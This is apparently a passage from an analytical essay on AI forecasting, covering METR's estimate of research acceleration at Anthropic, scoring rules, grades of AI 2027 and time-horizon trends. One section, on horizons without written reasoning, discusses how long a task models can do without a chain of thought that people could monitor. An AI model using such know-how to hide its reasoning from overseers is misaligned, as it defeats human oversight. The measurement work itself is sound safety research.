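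Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy.

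METR disclosed some limits on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. If Anthropic wanted to appear below its threshold, these pressures would more likely lead METR to understate a finding than to exaggerate it. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up.

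### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above Anthropic's threshold of 2, so the benchmark data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2.

Someone who doubted beforehand that progress would accelerate should give a lower figure. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A forecaster who had expected 1.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2, would arrive at an estimate of about 1.7 after taking the AECI result into account, with less than a one in ten chance of a ratio of 2 or more. METR's team had also been sceptical. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of part of METR's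 report, explains that a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because returns to research diminish and progress relies on growing compute. Most of the team nevertheless settled on about 2, partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see.

The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts acceleration from every cause. If it does, METR's overall estimate is right at the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, interprets the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. But in its August statement, Anthropic compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. For AI to double the pace relative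 to what it would have been without AI, at the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, near the top of METR's range.

That calculation assumes progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the pace without AI might have fallen to 90% of its earlier level, and a doubling of the overall pace would mean that AI had made progress 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The choice of reference period also affects the result. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If a more typical pace was 20% faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

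METR had about a year of scores after the breakpoint. If the true ratio is 1.9, narrowing the interval enough to exclude 2 would take more than three years of scores at an unchanged pace, even if the old slope were known exactly. This estimate assumes that models keep arriving at regular intervals, which makes the error in a slope inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power of 1.5.

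A company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the result is unclear. The AECI result would trigger a rule that treats the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2, but not a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning if missing a crossing would do more harm than a false alarm. If it would do four times as much harm, the company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 20%. A 40% chance is then enough to act on, but the sceptical forecaster's chance of less than 10% is not.

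## How earlier trend forecasts turned out

How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on how well similar forecasts have done. Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI yet, but several forecasts of the indicators have come due, or are close enough to their target dates that the direction of their error is clear.

### Scoring a crossing date

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. When the forecasts are dates on which a trend will cross a threshold, half the crossings should come before the forecaster's median date and 80% should fall inside the 80% range. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who gives every threshold the same very wide range can be calibrated while knowing nothing about any of them.

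A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For someone whose real belief is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The plain distance between *p* and *o* is not proper. Someone who believes 70% would expect a distance of 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

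A crossing-date forecast gives a probability *F*(*t*) of crossing by each date *t*. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all those dates:

∫ (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*,

where *O*(*t*) is 0 before the crossing and 1 afterwards. If the forecaster names one date with certainty, the score is just the number of years by which it was wrong.

Here are two invented forecasters, with one probability for the end of each year.

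| Crossed by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2027 | 40% | 5% |
| 2028 | 70% | 20% |
| 2029 | 85% | 50% |

If the indicator crosses during 2027, the early forecaster scores 0.48 over the four years and the late one 1.79.

If the indicator hasn't crossed by the end of 2028, we can still add up the scores for the first three years, which gives the early forecaster 0.66 and the late one 0.04. The scoring rule stays proper if we stop the sum at today's date, but not if we wait for a crossing before scoring anyone, because the early crossings come in first. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives ten thresholds a median of 2031, and five of them are crossed before then. Anyone who checks in 2030 and counts only the crossings will conclude that the forecaster predicted dates that were much too late.

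Scorecards often don't grade forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the coming of superintelligence. It marks his forecast of AI doing an AI researcher's work by 2027 as "open" and his forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending". This is fair to forecasts made without probabilities, but it leaves the essay's most important claims out of the grade.

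Readers can also check probabilities before the event by measuring how much they move. A calibrated forecaster's probability starts at *p* and ends at 0 or 1, and the squared changes along the way should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). Much more movement than that, over many forecasts, suggests overreaction to news. Eli Lifland's *AI 2027* model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so the expected total is about 0.25. The corrections to the model lowered the probability to about 30%. In November 2026 he thought an even more capable system would probably arrive in 2027, so his probability must have gone back above 50%. Those moves add up to at least 0.10, which is no sign of overreaction. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the fall to zero will take the total past 0.35, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster only occasionally.

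Unclear wording can make a forecast impossible to score. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year check on their own predictions, includes a 20% chance that AI would match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the video game Slay the Spire 2. AI agents now play the game, but apparently with software built specially for it, and the forecaster had assumed general-purpose software, so the prediction remains unresolved.

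### METR's one-month projection

In its March 2025 paper on long software tasks, METR extended its seven-month doubling trend and projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

The seven-month trend line reaches about 5 hours in early September 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is right, the line was too low by a factor of eight, or three doublings. The April 2027 crossing calculated earlier from Astra's horizon is a year and a half before METR's range begins. A return to seven-month doublings would delay it by just seven months, to November 2027. For the crossing to fall within METR's range, horizons would have to double only about once a year from now on.

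METR has changed its tasks twice since the forecast, which makes the comparison harder, but progress was already faster than forecast on the original tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on them, while the forecast was about 1 hour 25 minutes. METR had also warned in its abstract that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. A forecast based on that faster trend would have been more accurate than the headline figure.

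After METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* described growth as about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. The November press figures give a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. They show no slowdown, but the predicted one could still come by the end of 2027.

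### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its writers to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) assigns each prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 moved at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category, which gives a lower grade, because they don't think computing power should dominate a measure of AI progress.

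The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the scenario's fictional leading company reached that value.

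METR's 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The published curve is the forecast to score because it is what readers saw in 2025. The comparison with the model's trajectory is still useful for judging the model.

AI Futures Project found most of its qualitative predictions on pace, but some of those were easy. For example, the forecasters admit that companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the forecast was published. They were clearly wrong about the top company's lead, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at zero to two.

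At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than spanning 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This was one of the indicators running behind the scenario in early 2026, but it looked quite different ten months later, after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as concluding that, if METR is right, the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Eighteen months after *AI 2027* was published, that would mean progress at nearly 1.3 times the predicted pace.

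METR's estimate implies that AI made Anthropic's overall progress, which includes growth in computing power, about 1.7 times as fast. If software supplies half of that progress, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce this speedup. That is more than 1.9, which probably explains why the forecasters count the estimate as ahead.

The five-month figure is only as reliable as METR's estimate, which has a wide range. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If so, the acceleration is weaker evidence for the scenario.

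Although *AI 2027* may turn out too slow about AI's effect on research, it may have been too fast about time horizons, the benchmark it used to predict that effect. Its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's press-reported trend gives a 50% horizon of about 86 hours by then. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon, which would put it at roughly 8 to 22 hours.

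### What the expert panel expected

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 from the general public.

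On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months to go. Naam's figure for the same model, about 4 hours, would exceed all three.

We can compare the panel with simple extrapolations from the same 1.5 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% horizon |
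|---|---|
| Public, median | 3.0 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| METR's pace since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours |
| METR's pace since 2024 (89 days) | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median matches the old seven-month trend almost exactly, though METR had published the two faster paces three months earlier. METR calculated those paces from 50% horizons, but it finds very similar trends at 80%. By the ratios above, GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours in September. If so, the experts' median is already too low, and one of the two faster extrapolations will probably be closest.

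The panel's forecasts for later years look worse. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take about two and a half years or more. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but the experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then nearly stop. GPT-6 Astra may have passed eight hours within five months of the survey.

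### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers also measure how long a task a model can do when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because people can't monitor reasoning that a model never writes down. The *Think Fast* paper extrapolated data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that this task length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

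In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the new model on the same tasks without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. It estimated a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone. By these estimates, the 2028 forecast came true more than a year early, and the end-of-decade forecast may have come true too.

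The estimate depends heavily on invented data, though. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the set has too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The ordinary fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the interval. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail all of them, which cut the horizon to 19 minutes. Adding only three imaginary benchmarks gave 43 minutes, and removing the benchmarks with nearly perfect scores instead gave 9 minutes.

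A commenter asked what justified adding the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that the model does badly on some quite short puzzles, such as sudoku, so a fuller test set would surely have included long tasks it couldn't do. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many failures to add.

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy matched or beat that of the earlier GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and was almost 20 percentage points higher on average across the whole set. Fitting each benchmark separately and keeping the 16 with usable fits shows no progress, with a typical horizon of 2 to 3 minutes compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But this method excludes the benchmarks that Astra has mastered, where much of the improvement happened. The forecast was almost certainly too slow, but we don't know by how much.

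### Metaculus and the researcher surveys

Some forecast dates have moved later. In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2026. On July 26, 2026, the median was August 23, 2028. In more than three years, the expected wait had shrunk only from about three years to two.

This may be partly because the question requires a single system that can pass a demanding kind of Turing test, learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, and do some easier tasks. Companies have little reason to build or test for that combination, so the date can move later even while AI improves quickly at other tasks. Over a longer period, though, Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus dates for weak and strong general AI moved closer, from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

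AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, before moving them earlier in 2026. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Zvi argues that many of the people making these late changes should have updated months before, since the companies had been reporting much the same thing.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The first date therefore moved about as much after a year of major AI progress as it can when the question is reworded. The surveys show that researchers now expect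 these milestones sooner, but the specific years are weak evidence of when they will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast for artificial general intelligence has a similar difficulty, because scoring it will depend on a vote of the forecasters. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore only 40%, half of 80%. Interpolating between the panel's published dates suggests that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

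### Extrapolation against judgement

So far, simple extrapolation has predicted time horizons at least as well as expert judgement has. Extending the recent, faster trend gave the best forecasts. Extending the long-term trend underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it even more. This record covers less than two years and one family of measurements, all from a period when growth was speeding up, which favors forecasts based on the latest data. If growth slows in 2027, forecasts that extend the recent trend will do worst.

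The results for other indicators are less clear. Respondents to a forecasting survey for 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that overshooting on benchmarks is not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

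Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast can be tested over a longer period. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* writers. Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, and so more or less predicted the data-center boom. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

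Cotra's estimate that algorithms improve by 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 over five years, while 200% a year compounds to a factor of 243. That 65-fold gap equals about four and a half years of the growth in affordable training that she projected from 2025 on. She had said she was least sure of this input. It came mainly from a study of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy. Her extrapolations of money and chips held up for five years, but the forecast went wrong because she drew the algorithmic trend from the wrong kind of task.

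### The forecasts people remember

Anyone who looks back for forecasters with good records will find some, even if nobody had any skill. If 64 people guess at random whether each of six indicators will come in above or below some level, on average one of them will get all six right, and many people will listen to that person's seventh guess.

Vivid forecasts also get more attention than dull ones. Many people have graded *AI 2027*, which gave dates and told a frightening story, but hardly anyone goes back to check a forecast that AI would keep improving at about the same rate. Sceptics who never gave a number can't be marked wrong. Heinz von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population is still famous 66 years later, even though its date has passed and it was wrong. People have forgotten other population forecasts that were just as bad but less vivid.

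A standing panel avoids some of this, because it records everyone's answers before the outcome, so they can be scored later. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer, and nobody can tell yet whether they moved too little.

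### No resolved cases

None of these results tests the last step, predicting transformative AI from a benchmark. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Waiting won't fix this, because the arrival of transformative AI will supply only one case. If a forecaster's 80% ranges really do contain the answer 80% of the time, it takes about 16 independent cases, on average, to favor that conclusion by 20 to 1 over the possibility that they contain it only 50% of the time.

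We can learn something from a forecaster's record on benchmarks if their date for transformative AI depends on benchmark progress. Epoch AI reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster benchmark gains than other forecasters did. Someone who predicted transformative AI in the 2040s because they thought AI was four years from completing eight-hour tasks should now move that date earlier.

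But forecasters can also predict a late date because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Two forecasters could have agreed in 2025 that AI would do 40-hour benchmark tasks by September 2026, while one expected transformative AI two years after that and the other expected it twenty years after. Both would be right about the benchmark, so we'd need to compare their forecasts of things they disagree about, such as how often agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. Hardly anyone has published forecasts like these.
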